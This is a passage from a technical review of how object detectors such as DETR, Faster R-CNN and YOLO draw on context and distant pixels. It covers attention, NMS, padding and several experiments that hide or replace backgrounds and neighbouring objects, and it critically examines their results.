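### Global attention in DETR

DETR uses attention in two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Its convolutional backbone first shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so an image of 1,280 by 800 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 25, or 1,000 tokens. In each encoder layer, every token can use information from all 1,000.

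Carion and colleagues trained versions of DETR with different numbers of encoder layers. AP was 40.6 with the standard six layers and 36.7 with none, a drop of 3.9 points. For large objects, the drop was 6.0 points. The team suggests that the encoder uses the whole scene to separate objects. In their pictures of the attention weights, tokens on one animal mostly draw on other tokens on that animal.

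This is moderate evidence that DETR benefits from global attention. The version without an encoder also had about 8 million fewer parameters and six fewer layers, so some of the drop in performance may come from its smaller size. Carion and colleagues did not test an encoder of the same size restricted to nearby tokens, which would have isolated the benefit of attending to distant tokens. Removing the encoder also does not make DETR local, because the backbone and decoder can still carry information from far away.

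In DETR's decoder, each object query (a slot for one prediction) uses attention to collect information from the encoder's output. Carion and colleagues describe this attention as "fairly local", with most of the weight on an object's extremities, such as its head or legs. But the encoder has already mixed information from across the image into its output, so, as with the cropped features in Faster R-CNN, the detector can draw on a small area of that output and still pick up context from a large area of the image.

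### Deformable attention

Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 tokens make a million pairs. In Deformable DETR, each token or slot instead has a reference point in the image and takes information from a small, fixed number of points around it. The layer uses the features of the token or slot to compute each point's offset from the reference point.

Even with fewer points, the layer can use information from distant pixels. Zhu and colleagues place no limit on the offsets, so a sampled point can lie far from the reference point. The layer also samples from four feature maps of different resolutions. The coarsest has 1/64 of the image's width and height, so one point on it summarises a large area.

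Deformable attention has no keys, so a distant object cannot attract weight by matching the query, as the elephant did in the worked case above when it received 87 per cent of the weight. The layer computes both the weights and the offsets from the features of the token or slot that is collecting the information. An elephant at a sampled point therefore contributes its value but cannot raise its own weight in that layer, and an elephant outside the sampled points contributes nothing directly. It can still have an indirect effect if an earlier layer has mixed its features into those that determine the offsets and weights.

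### Attention between objects

The slots in DETR's decoder also exchange information with one another. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, this exchange makes the slots compete, so they specialise in different objects.

Carion and colleagues found evidence for this when they ran NMS on the output of each decoder layer. After the first layer, NMS improved accuracy because several slots had predicted the same object, having not yet exchanged information about their predictions. The benefit shrank in later layers, where the slots could suppress one another's duplicates.

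The same exchange between slots lets a distant object change a detection. A slot that detects an elephant can pass information to one that detects a cup, even if their boxes are on opposite sides of the image. Deformable DETR keeps this route because Zhu and colleagues replaced only the attention that processes feature maps.

More objects in an image do not necessarily make a detector miss some, though. Carion and colleagues made an artificial image with 24 giraffes, and DETR found them all, although no training image had more than 13. This is a single image with objects of one class, so it is weak evidence about images that mix classes, such as elephants and cups.

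Researchers have also added attention between objects to two-stage detectors. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Relation Networks for Object Detection*, built a relation module for detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which otherwise classify each candidate separately. The module adds to each candidate's features a weighted sum of the features of all the candidates. Candidate m influences candidate n with the weight

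w(m, n) = g(m, n) × exp(a(m, n)) / Σ g(i, n) × exp(a(i, n)),

where the sum runs over all candidates i. The number a is an attention score like the one above, computed from the two candidates' features. The number g depends on their relative position and size, and it can be zero, in which case m has no direct influence on n.

On COCO, the module raised mAP from 29.6 to 31.9. To test whether this was only because the network was larger, Hu and colleagues enlarged the network without adding the module. Widening it added 0.1 points and deepening it added 0.3, so the exchange between candidates seems to account for most of the gain. When the geometric term g was removed from the module, mAP was 30.3, which suggests that the layout of the candidates matters as well as their appearance.

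It is less clear how much of this gain comes from other objects. Hu and colleagues show two examples of candidates that strongly influence others. In one, a person influences the detection of a baseball glove. In the other, several boxes around the same bicycle influence one another, which involves hardly any context.

### Chain reactions in NMS

NMS can create a non-local effect by removing a box whose own features and score have not changed. Suppose two people stand close together, and a detector has three candidate boxes labelled "person". A is on the left person with a score of 0.9, B straddles both people with a score of 0.8, and C is on the right person with a score of 0.6. The boxes are all 90 pixels wide and the same height, and each is 20 pixels to the right of the one before. The IoU is 70/110 = 0.64 for A and B and for B and C, but 50/130 = 0.38 for A and C.

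With a threshold of 0.5, NMS keeps A and deletes B. It also keeps C, which does not overlap A enough to be deleted, so the detector reports both people. Now someone covers the leftmost 20 pixels of A, which lie outside both B and C, and A's score falls to 0.4. B now has the highest score, so NMS keeps B and deletes A and C. The detector reports only one person, with a badly placed box, and C has disappeared although its pixels and score have not changed.

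In principle, longer chains could reach a distant box, as Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest. If a fourth box D overlapped only C, the loss of C would bring D back, and so on. But at a threshold of 0.5, a box can delete another of the same size only if the two are offset sideways by at most a third of their width. With boxes 90 pixels wide, a chain would need at least ten links to cross 300 pixels, and the scores would have to be in the right order at every link. This might happen in a crowd, but it is unlikely between an elephant and a cup in a living room.

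Many detectors also run NMS separately for each class, so an elephant box cannot delete a cup box, and a chain can only pass through boxes with the same label. The first round of NMS in Faster R-CNN is an exception because its candidate boxes do not have classes yet. This round uses an overlap threshold of 0.7, so when it deletes a box, a very similar one usually remains.

That first stage also has a route that does not depend on overlap. Only the 300 highest-scoring candidates go on to the second stage, so if a pasted elephant produces several new candidates with high scores, they can displace the lowest-scoring ones, wherever those are in the image. An object could disappear this way only if its best candidate was already near the cut-off.

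Detectors that work without NMS, such as DETR, cannot have a chain of this kind. Learned methods of removing duplicates can still have long-range effects, as the exchange between DETR's slots shows. Hu and colleagues also trained a relation module to replace NMS. One of its inputs is each box's rank by score, and mAP fell from 30.3 to 26.6 without this input. If covering one dog lowers the score of its box, the ranks of other "dog" boxes change too, even on the far side of the image.

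### Pooling, resizing and padding

Some networks use global pooling, in which they average their features over the whole image and add the result to the features of each candidate. This gives every pixel that contributes to the average some influence on every detection. A single object usually has little influence. On a feature map of 60 by 40 positions, an object that covers 24 of them contributes 1 per cent of the average.

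Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales features, has a similar effect during training, when it uses averages over whole images. In normal use it applies fixed numbers instead and, as Araujo and colleagues note, leaves the receptive field unchanged. An experimenter who leaves the network in training mode could therefore see non-local effects that the detector does not have in normal use.

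Resizing happens before the network processes the image, so a test for non-local effects needs two images of the same size. If someone adds a strip 400 pixels high to the bottom of an image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, the shorter side becomes 1,000 pixels, and Faster R-CNN shrinks the whole image by 40 per cent to bring that side back to 600. A cup 50 pixels wide becomes 30 pixels wide, whatever the strip contains.

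Other images can affect how DETR processes an image, because when it processes several together, it pads the smaller ones with zeros to match the size of the largest. Whether this changes any detections depends on how well the network ignores the padding.

Convolutional layers often add zeros around the edge of the image as well, so that their windows have something to cover there. This padding can reveal where an object is in the image. Take a row of seven identical pixels with the value 1, and a layer that adds up each pixel and its two neighbours. With a zero added at each end, the output is

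2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2.

The ends now differ from the middle, although the pixels were all the same. A second layer of the same kind gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5, so the border now affects values one position further in. After enough layers, a unit well inside the image can contain information about its distance from the edge.

Kayhan and van Gemert cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, which found that an object's absolute position can affect performance. This complicates experiments that move an object around. When the elephant in the living room moves, its neighbours and its distance from the edges of the image both change, and either could change its label. The cup does not move, so its own position cannot explain why it disappears.

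DETR receives positions directly through its positional encodings. When Carion and colleagues removed the encodings of image position, AP fell by 7.8 points but stayed above 32. Padding in the backbone may have supplied some of the missing position information, though they did not test this.

### Which routes does a trained detector use?

A detector's design determines which pixels can influence a detection, and training affects how much influence they have. In the street-scene network that Luo and colleagues studied, training widened the effective receptive field by half without changing the architecture. In DETR, training instead narrowed attention. Zhu and colleagues explain that the slots initially spread their attention almost evenly over the image, so that each of 1,000 tokens would receive about 0.1 per cent. By the end of training, the slots concentrate it on a few places at the extremities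 of objects.

A route for information from distant pixels may also fail to improve a detector's accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added globally pooled features to Faster R-CNN, mAP stayed at 29.6. Adding features from a region twice the size of each box raised it to 30.4, so context near the object was more useful than context from the whole image. The global features may still have helped some detections and harmed others, because average precision fell by 0.6 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and rose by 0.7 at 0.75. The unchanged mAP therefore does not prove that the detector ignored them.

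Attention weights also don't directly measure how much a detection depends on each token. A token with a large weight has little effect if its value vector is close to zero, and a token near the object may contain information from distant pixels.

Checking the candidates before NMS can narrow down how a particular non-local effect arose. Suppose the detector gives the cup a score of 0.6 in the original photograph, and the detection disappears when someone pastes in the elephant. If the cup's candidate still has a score of 0.6 just before NMS, NMS or a later step removed it. If the score has already fallen to 0.3, the cause lies earlier, in the features or in the choice of candidates. Rosenfeld and colleagues report only the final detections, so we cannot tell from their results which happened to the cup in the living room.

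## How much do detections depend on background and neighbouring objects?

Only experiments can show how much an object's surroundings matter to a trained detector. Researchers usually hide or replace the surroundings, leave the object unchanged, and count how many objects the detector still finds. Most of these experiments also change the background pixels inside the object's box, so non-local effects account for only part of the measured effect.

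### Painting over one class

Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, tested how much detectors rely on one class of object to find another. They took 5,000 COCO photographs and made 80 edited versions of the whole set, one per class. In the "person" version, they painted every person grey, except where a person overlapped an object of another class. They ran Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, an early one-stage detector, on the edited versions and compared each class's AP with its AP on the original photographs.

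The table shows what percentage of the original AP remained for some of the most affected pairs. A dash means they did not list the pair for that detector.

| Class to detect | Class painted grey | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | Person | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Toothbrush | Person | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Kite | Person | 63.4 | – |
| Mobile phone | Person | 65.2 | 78.0 |
| Remote control | Person | 66.5 | 86.5 |
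| Skis | Person | 70.9 | 84.9 |
| Baseball bat | Person | 75.6 | 70.2 |
| Knife | Dining table | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| Orange | Bowl | – | 65.8 |

Painting over the people cut Faster R-CNN's AP for snowboards from 30.5 to about 10.6. YOLOv2's AP for toothbrushes fell by a larger proportion, but the loss was less than 5 points because the AP was only 6.0 to begin with.

These pairs are unusual. Among the ten classes that each detector found most accurately, such as bears, zebras and trains, painting over another class usually changed AP by less than 4 per cent. The one clear exception was the frisbee, which kept 84.4 per cent of its AP in Faster R-CNN when people were painted over. Nemes and Jordan conclude that detectors usually do not depend strongly on a neighbouring class. When they do, the same classes tend to be affected in both detectors, which suggests that the dependence comes from the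 photographs rather than the detector's design.

Painting an object grey does not fully remove it, because its outline remains. When Nemes and Jordan painted the stop signs themselves grey, Faster R-CNN kept 57.5 per cent of its AP for stop signs. Painting the snowboards grey changed the AP for snowboards by less than 9 per cent. A grey silhouette of a person may still help a detector find a snowboard, in which case the true dependence is larger than the table suggests.

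The effect of neighbouring objects could also be smaller than the study measured. A person on a snowboard usually extends into the snowboard's box, so painting over the person in grey also covers part of that box. A large grey shape might also disturb a detector wherever it is. The study has no control with grey shapes of the same size painted elsewhere in the photographs, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the paint.

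### Hiding everything outside the box

Kayhan and van Gemert hid all the surroundings instead of one class. In their toy experiment with pullovers and shirts, they also tested a network that cropped the image, as R-CNN does. The table shows the percentage of objects each of the three networks labelled correctly.

| Surrounding items | Crops the image | Crops the features | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
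| None (black) | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual items for the class, 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Usual items for the class, always | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Swapped between the classes after training | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0 |

The collapse after the swap happened only when the surroundings had predicted the label perfectly during training, while the clothing alone was enough for about 88 per cent. When the surroundings were right only 75 per cent of the time, they added 1.2 points for cropped features and 3.5 points without cropping. Surroundings rarely predict the label perfectly in real scenes, so the toy experiment shows how far context can override an object but doesn't measure how often this happens.

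Kayhan and van Gemert then tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and a version of R-CNN on COCO photographs. For each labelled object, they blacked out everything outside its box, then gradually restored the surroundings, starting with 5 pixels on each side, then 10, 25, 50, 100 and so on up to the full image. They counted how many objects each detector labelled correctly and were lenient about the position of the predicted box, so the results mostly reflect labelling.

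Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 did best with 100 pixels of surroundings on each side, reaching accuracies of 90.2 and 87 per cent. Accuracy fell with more, and for about three-quarters of the classes it was higher with some surroundings than with the full image. This fits Hu and colleagues' earlier finding that features from a region twice the size of the box helped more than features from the whole image. Distant surroundings may interfere with detection, but blacking them out might also help simply by removing other objects and indicating roughly where the target is.

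### Hiding the object instead

In the reverse test, Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out the object's box and kept the surroundings. YOLOv3 scored 4.7 points higher with the object hidden than with the surroundings hidden. Faster R-CNN also scored far above chance (about 1.3 per cent for 80 classes), while R-CNN scored at chance. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN could still label hidden traffic lights, but both lost more than 70 per cent on dogs and fire hydrants.

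A black box hides what an object looks like but reveals its position, size and shape. For example, a tall, narrow box above a street is probably a traffic light. YOLOv3 did 3.5 per cent better on televisions when they were hidden, perhaps because a black rectangle in a living room looks like a television that is switched off. R-CNN's failure does not rule out that detectors use the box's position and shape, because R-CNN received only the cropped box, stretched to a fixed square, and so lacked this information as well as the surroundings.

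Hiding an object's surroundings has a different problem, because the network can mix the blank area into the object's features. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports this effect in object retrieval, where a system searches a collection for images of a particular object. When blanking the surroundings made a search fail, the object's features had become most similar to those of plain backgrounds. The effect was far stronger for small objects and occurred in a convolutional network as well as in transformers.

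Detectors use similar networks, so black surroundings probably disturb them too. This would fit Kayhan and van Gemert's test, in which the largest losses were on objects that are often small in photographs. Faster R-CNN lost 61 per cent on bottles, and YOLOv3 lost more than 65 per cent on baseball gloves, handbags and books. Without any surroundings, YOLOv3 did slightly better on cats, beds and giraffes, which are usually larger. Kayhan and van Gemert acknowledge that object size matters but did not analyse it.

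Both problems make context look more important than it is. The black box leaves some information about the hidden object, and blacking out the surroundings does more than remove information. The 4.7 points are therefore weak evidence that YOLOv3 relies more on the surroundings than on the object. The differences between classes are more convincing because the two studies used different methods and partly agree. In both studies, handbags and baseball gloves depended on their surroundings, while cats and giraffes did not.

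### Scoring how well an object fits a scene

ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, replaces backgrounds with other photographs instead of black paint. To compare suitable and unsuitable backgrounds, they needed a number for how well an object fits a scene, and they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / (−log P(o, p)).

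P(o) is the share of photographs that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 50 contain a pizza, 40 show a pizzeria, and 30 show both. If pizzas were unrelated to pizzerias, we would expect 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2 photographs with both. The actual number, 30, is 15 times as high, and NPMI is log 15 / (−log 0.03) = 0.77.

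NPMI is 0 when an object and a scene occur together as often as chance predicts. It reaches 1 when neither occurs without the other and approaches −1 when they never occur together. In the benchmark, a pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated these values from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. Nobody has labelled all the objects in these photographs, so they used YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, to find them. If YOLO-World relies on context, it will find too many pizzas in pizzerias and too few in gardens, which would exaggerate the values. The values have correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 with those calculated using the five detectors in the benchmark, but those detectors may share the bias.

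### Objects on new backgrounds

The main experiment used 1,079 COCO photographs with one labelled object each. Zlotnikov and colleagues cut out the object and pasted it onto 30 new backgrounds, from very incompatible to very compatible. In another experiment, they replaced the background of 4,952 photographs, most with several objects, and kept all the objects. They then checked whether the detectors still found one randomly chosen object in each photograph. They also tried artificial backgrounds, including plain colours and blurry noise.

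The table shows how much the number of missed objects changed relative to the original photographs. The columns for plain colour and noise count all labelled objects.

| Detector | New scene, one object | New scene, several objects | Plain colour | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | +71.8% | +42.6% | +67.1% |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | +51.4% | +9.2% | +22.9% |
| YOLO26 | +158.6% | +23.5% | −2.7% | +10.8% |
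| D-FINE | +151.5% | +57.0% | +10.8% | +36.8% |
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | +27.1% | +6.5% | +24.2% |

Because these percentages are relative, a large increase can mean only a few more missed objects. For example, if a detector misses 4 objects in 100 on the original backgrounds and 13 on the new ones, its misses increase by 225 per cent. YOLO26 kept 93 per cent of its AP on average in the first column, although its misses more than doubled.

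The increases are smaller when there are several objects, perhaps because the other objects stay in the image and still provide useful context. But detectors also tend to miss more objects in busy photographs to begin with, so the same number of additional misses would be a smaller percentage increase.

Replacing a background with a plain colour removes all its information, yet this did less harm than replacing it with a new scene. This suggests that the new scenes did harm mainly by disturbing the detectors or pointing to the wrong class, rather than by removing useful context. The extra misses caused by noise are a sign of interference. The comparison with new scenes is rough, because those results cover one object per photograph and blending slightly changed the pasted objects' brightness and sharpness.

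Plain-coloured backgrounds also did much less harm here than black surroundings did in Kayhan and van Gemert's test. One likely reason is that Zlotnikov and colleagues kept the neighbouring objects, while Kayhan and van Gemert painted over them. If so, neighbouring objects provide more of the useful context than the background does. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different detectors and measures.

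The benchmark also includes rotated and shrunken objects, which detectors missed about twice as often. These edits change the object's own pixels, so we can learn little about context from them. For objects moved within their own photographs, Zlotnikov and colleagues' summary gives an average change in misses of −16.4 per cent, but the results for the five detectors average +16.4 per cent, so the minus sign must be a mistake.

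### How reliable are the increases?

In the experiment with one object, false positives fell by 33 to 61 per cent on the new backgrounds, and total detections fell by 31 to 44 per cent. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this combination of more misses and fewer detections "prediction suppression". However, they chose backgrounds with nothing to detect. Ordinary photographs contain unlabelled objects and other things that a detector might report, so an emptier background should reduce both false positives and total detections even if context has no effect on whether the pasted object is detected.

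One of the paper's controls repeated the experiment but measured compatibility by the raw frequency with which an object and a scene occur together. D-FINE, YOLO26 and Deformable DETR then missed 2 to 15 per cent fewer objects than on the original backgrounds, but their total detections still fell by 32 to 38 per cent. The drop in total detections therefore cannot be evidence that context suppressed the object.

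This control also casts doubt on the size of the main result. With raw frequency, the change in missed objects ranged from −14.9 per cent for YOLO26 to +23.0 per cent for RF-DETR. In another control, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by how similarly the names of the object and the scene are spelled, which should have nothing to do with detection, yet the number of missed objects rose by 40 to 126 per cent. Both controls averaged over equally large groups of backgrounds, so the averages should have been similar if the backgrounds were the same. The difference suggests that the two controls used different backgrounds, but there is no explanation of how or why.

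The figures of 90 to 227 per cent come from an average that weights every stretch of the NPMI scale equally. The relatively few backgrounds at the extremes therefore strongly affect the average, and detectors did worst at the incompatible end, at least. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that suppression occurs whichever measure they use, but with raw frequency three of the five detectors missed fewer objects. It seems safe to say that an incompatible background makes current detectors miss more objects, but not that a new background typically doubles or triples the number.

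### Do boxes disappear, or do their scores fall?

A detector can miss an object because its box scores below the reporting threshold or because there is no suitable box. To tell these cases apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for boxes with a score of at least 0.01 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. They call these boxes candidates, although they are outputs at a very low threshold rather than the detector's internal candidates. In detectors that use NMS, they are the boxes left after it has been applied.

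They divided the new backgrounds into fifths by NPMI and compared each fifth with the original photographs. The table shows the changes in the share of objects with at least one such box and in the average score of the best box.

| Compatibility | Objects with a box | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
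| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

The boxes disappeared much more often than their scores fell. Zlotnikov and colleagues take this to mean that an unsuitable background prevents a detector from forming a candidate.

The average score, however, includes only objects that had a box in both the original and the edited photograph. Suppose a detector finds ten objects, eight with a score of 0.9 and two with a score of 0.3. On a new background, the eight keep their scores and the other two fall to 0.005. The drop in those two scores reduces the share of objects with a box by 20 per cent, but the average score does not change because it covers only the other eight. A box also counts as lost if it shifts so far that its IoU drops below 0.5.

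The experiment therefore shows that many missed objects have no usable box even at a very low threshold, but it doesn't show why. Finding out would require examining the internal candidates before thresholds and NMS are applied. In practice, lowering the reporting threshold recovers only some of the missed objects, and a substantial gap remained even when Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered it to nearly zero.

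This pattern was also less general than they suggest. With artificial backgrounds, boxes and scores fell by similar amounts: 8.4 and 6.3 per cent for noise, 4.7 and 4.1 for colour gradients, and 2.8 and 3.0 for plain colours. Small objects were again affected most, and with noise in the background the share of them with a box fell by 22.0 per cent.

### Why did detectors do best in middling scenes?

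The table above shows the smallest loss in the middle fifth, so detection does not improve steadily as a background becomes more compatible. Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in unedited COCO photographs, which rules out pasting as the only cause. They used a scene classifier to label each photograph, calculated NPMI for 36,335 labelled objects, and divided the objects into fifths.

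All five detectors had their highest AP in the middle fifth, where objects and scenes occur together about as often as chance predicts. In the least compatible fifth, AP was 23 to 35 per cent lower and the detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects. In the most compatible fifth, AP was 6 to 14 per cent lower and they missed 8 to 23 per cent more.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn very specifically how objects usually appear in familiar scenes. A detector might therefore miss an object pasted into a compatible scene because its lighting, size or position is wrong. This is a conjecture, since they did not vary these properties within compatible scenes. It also does not explain the results on unedited photographs well, because the objects in them have natural lighting and are in their original positions.

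A simpler explanation is that the fifths contain different objects. Sinks, ovens and toothbrushes usually appear in particular rooms, while people and cars appear in many kinds of scene. If the room-specific classes are smaller or harder to detect, AP would be lower in the most compatible fifth even if detectors ignored context. Comparing objects of the same class and similar size across the fifths would test this. The same objection applies to the least compatible fifth, but in that case the experiment with new backgrounds provides independent evidence that context matters.

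The decline in AP for the most compatible backgrounds also depends on how compatibility is measured. When Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by raw frequency, AP rose at first and then levelled off. The apparent harm from very compatible scenes may therefore come from the sorting method, although the harm from very incompatible ones is well supported.

### Unusual neighbours

Gairola and colleagues used NPMI between pairs of objects rather than between objects and scenes. For each class, they compared COCO photographs that contained at least one of its most typical neighbours and none of its least typical ones with photographs that contained at least one of the least typical and none of the most typical. With untypical neighbours, AP was 9.5 points lower for a small version of Co-DINO, a transformer detector, 5.4 points lower for a larger version, and 6.3 points lower for Grounding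 DINO. They compared only the two extremes, so they could not test for a peak in the middle.

They had calculated typicality from COCO itself, so the gap might have been a quirk of that dataset. To check, they recalculated typicality from Objects365, another large collection of labelled photographs, and divided the COCO photographs again. The gap shrank from 9.2 to 8.1 points for a retrained Co-DINO and from 6.3 to 5.4 for Grounding DINO, so the choice of statistics explains only a small part of it.

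Real photographs with unusual neighbours may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues used an image generator to create scenes with a chosen number of objects. The table shows how many points of AP the detectors lost in atypical scenes. In scenes with no neighbours, only the background varied.

| Neighbours in the scene | Co-DINO | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
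| 2 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

An unusual background or a single unusual neighbour made little difference to AP, but the gap grew sharply with two unusual neighbours and then stayed about the same as more were added. AP covers every object in the scene, so with two unusual neighbours, when three objects are out of place, we cannot tell which of them the detector missed. Grounding DINO also helped to filter the generated scenes, which may have removed some scenes where it would have detected objects poorly.

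To check whether the generated objects looked worse in unusual combinations, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list what they could identify in an early version of the scenes. People named the main object in 98.3 per cent of scenes where it was alone and 97.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared with objects it never accompanies in the COCO training photographs. For an image classifier, the figures were 98.0 and 67.0 per cent. The objects were therefore still recognisable to people, but the comparison did not include a detector, so the classifier's 31-point drop may not be typical of detectors.

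### Does training on edited images help?

If detectors learn to rely on context from their training photographs, adding photographs that break the usual associations might reduce this reliance. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO plus about 11,000 edited images, which enlarged the training set by 9 per cent. They trained eight versions, each with a different kind of edit, and tested them on 990 unedited photographs. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.877 without edited images and between 0.888 and 0.904 with them. Noise in the background gave the highest AP.

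They also report 9 to 22 per cent fewer missed objects. In every row of their results, AP and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, so one seems to have been calculated from the other, and the reduction in misses is probably not a separate finding. The photographs contain about seven labelled objects each, so the listed 0.123 misses per image would mean that YOLO26 missed fewer than 2 per cent of objects, which is implausible.

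The higher AP could also come from more training, because every version with edited images trained on 9 per cent more images for the same number of passes. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that repeating photographs usually makes a detector worse, but they did not check this by training a version with 11,000 repeated, unedited photographs.

Their strongest claim for training on new backgrounds is that it improves robustness to other kinds of edits by 11.3 points. This figure compares the retrained detector's average over four kinds of edits with the baseline's average over five, which includes background replacement, the edit on which the baseline did worst. On the same four edits, the baseline keeps 87.2 per cent of its AP and the retrained detector keeps 88.0 per cent, an improvement of less than one point.

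On new backgrounds, the retrained detector kept 38.5 per cent of its AP, compared with 34.6 per cent for the baseline. This modest gain is hard to interpret because Zlotnikov and colleagues do not explain why both figures are so far below the 93 per cent that YOLO26 kept in the main experiment.

In a more targeted method, Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into training photographs, favouring classes that rarely appear with the largest object in the photograph. A class that never appears with it was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a co-occurrence score (NPMI) of 0.2, which is typical of common pairs. They finished training with a small number of generated scenes containing unusual combinations of objects.

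In the generated test scenes, the average gap for Co-DINO fell from 6.3 points with standard training to 3.9 with randomly pasted objects and 2.1 with the targeted method. On real COCO photographs, the corresponding gaps were 9.2, 9.0 and 8.5. AP on photographs with untypical neighbours rose from 44.0 to 45.5, but AP on those with typical neighbours rose too, so the gap hardly narrowed.

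## Which detection errors come from context?

Detectors learn to use context because it often helps, especially when an object is small, blurred or partly hidden. But when the surroundings are misleading, a detector that relies on them can miss an object, report one that is absent, assign the wrong class or misplace a box.

### Why context helps

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, use Bayes' rule to describe how an object's appearance and its background combine. Written as odds, the rule is

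P(O | F, B) / P(not O | F, B) = [P(F | O, B) / P(F | not O, B)] × [P(O | B) / P(not O | B)].

O means that the object is present, F is the appearance of the object's region, and B is the background. The first bracket measures how strongly the appearance indicates the object, and the second gives the odds of finding the object against that background.

Suppose a computer mouse is twice as likely as anything else to look like a certain dark smudge. Next to a keyboard, where 60 per cent of regions contain a mouse, the odds that the smudge is a mouse are 2 × 60/40 = 3, or 75 per cent. On a football pitch, where 1 per cent of regions do, the odds are 2 × 1/99, or about 2 per cent. If the picture is sharp and the appearance favours a mouse by 1,000 to 1, the probabilities rise to 99.9 and 91 per cent. Context therefore determines the answer only when the appearance is unclear. Training rewards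 detector scores that behave in a similar way, although a detector does not calculate these terms separately.

Borji trained image classifiers on crops from COCO to measure how well an object's surroundings predict its class. Accuracy was 69.7 per cent with only the surroundings, out to twice the size of the object's box, 86.7 per cent with only the object, and at most 87.7 per cent with both. The surroundings contain a lot of information about the class, but most of it is redundant when the object is visible.

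Small objects depend on context more than large ones do. When Borji placed each COCO object alone on a white background, Faster R-CNN's AP for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels fell from 21.5 to 7.5. For objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels, it rose from 46.6 to 49.9. When he removed the background but kept all the objects in an image, AP for small objects was 17.5, so neighbouring objects may provide much of the useful context. The comparison is rough because the first test used a separate image for each object, which gave the detector many more chances to report false positives.

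### Early attempts to add context

*Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (Gupta, Hariharan and Malik, 2015) adds context to Fast R-CNN in two ways. The first predicts whether each detected person has a baseball bat, a handbag or one of 13 other accessories, and where it is. The detector then combines these predictions with its own features.

With a VGG-16 backbone, this raised average AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 31.4 to 32.8 for the 15 accessories. AP rose from 21.4 to 27.7 for baseball bats and from 37.5 to 43.2 for baseball gloves. A bat can be almost indistinguishable from the background, but the batter's pose shows where to look for it. AP did not change for mobile phones and fell slightly for surfboards and tennis rackets.

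The second method covers all classes. It selects the 15 image regions that most confidently indicate some class, and adds the whole image as a sixteenth. Each region then contributes information to a candidate box according to its position relative to the box. Overall mAP rose from 41.9 to 42.8, and from 14.0 to 15.7 for small objects. With AlexNet, an older and weaker backbone, overall mAP rose more, from 30.8 to 33.1. This fits the odds calculation, since context adds more when the detector extracts less from the object itself.

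Context could not help if the detector had no suitable candidate box. When Gupta and colleagues added the true boxes to the candidates, the gain from context with VGG-16 doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 points.

### Limits on what context can add

*Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) estimates how much a detector could gain if it knew the other objects in the image perfectly. For example, suppose 20 "mouse" detections have similar scores and 10 of them are right. If 8 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones come from images with a keyboard, ranking those 10 first makes 8 of the top 10 correct, instead of about 5.

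Barnea and Ben-Shahar estimated how much relations between objects could improve Faster R-CNN's detections on COCO. They took the context from human labels and chose the most helpful relation for each class. The possible gain was 5.5 points of AP for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. Faster R-CNN already uses some context through its receptive fields, so these figures are upper bounds on what explicit relations between objects could add, not on the total value of context.

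At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, most of the gains shrank to little more than random context produced. To find out why, Barnea and Ben-Shahar took equal numbers of confident right and wrong detections and tested how well context could separate them, a task on which guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The table shows the best accuracy for SSD, a one-stage detector, on driving photographs from the KITTI dataset.

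| Class | Background mistaken for the object | Another class mistaken for the object | Badly placed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 65% | 75% | 57% |
| Pedestrian | 61% | 67% | 55% |
| Cyclist | 64% | 58% | 54% |

Context was least useful for identifying badly placed boxes. A keyboard makes a nearby mouse more plausible, so it can raise the score of a box that cuts the mouse in half as well as one that fits it.

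### Objects missed in unfamiliar settings

If an object's surroundings make it seem unlikely, its score may fall below the reporting threshold. For example, in an image from the driving simulator CARLA, YOLOv8 correctly detected three of four vehicles, but only one after Son and colleagues masked the road.

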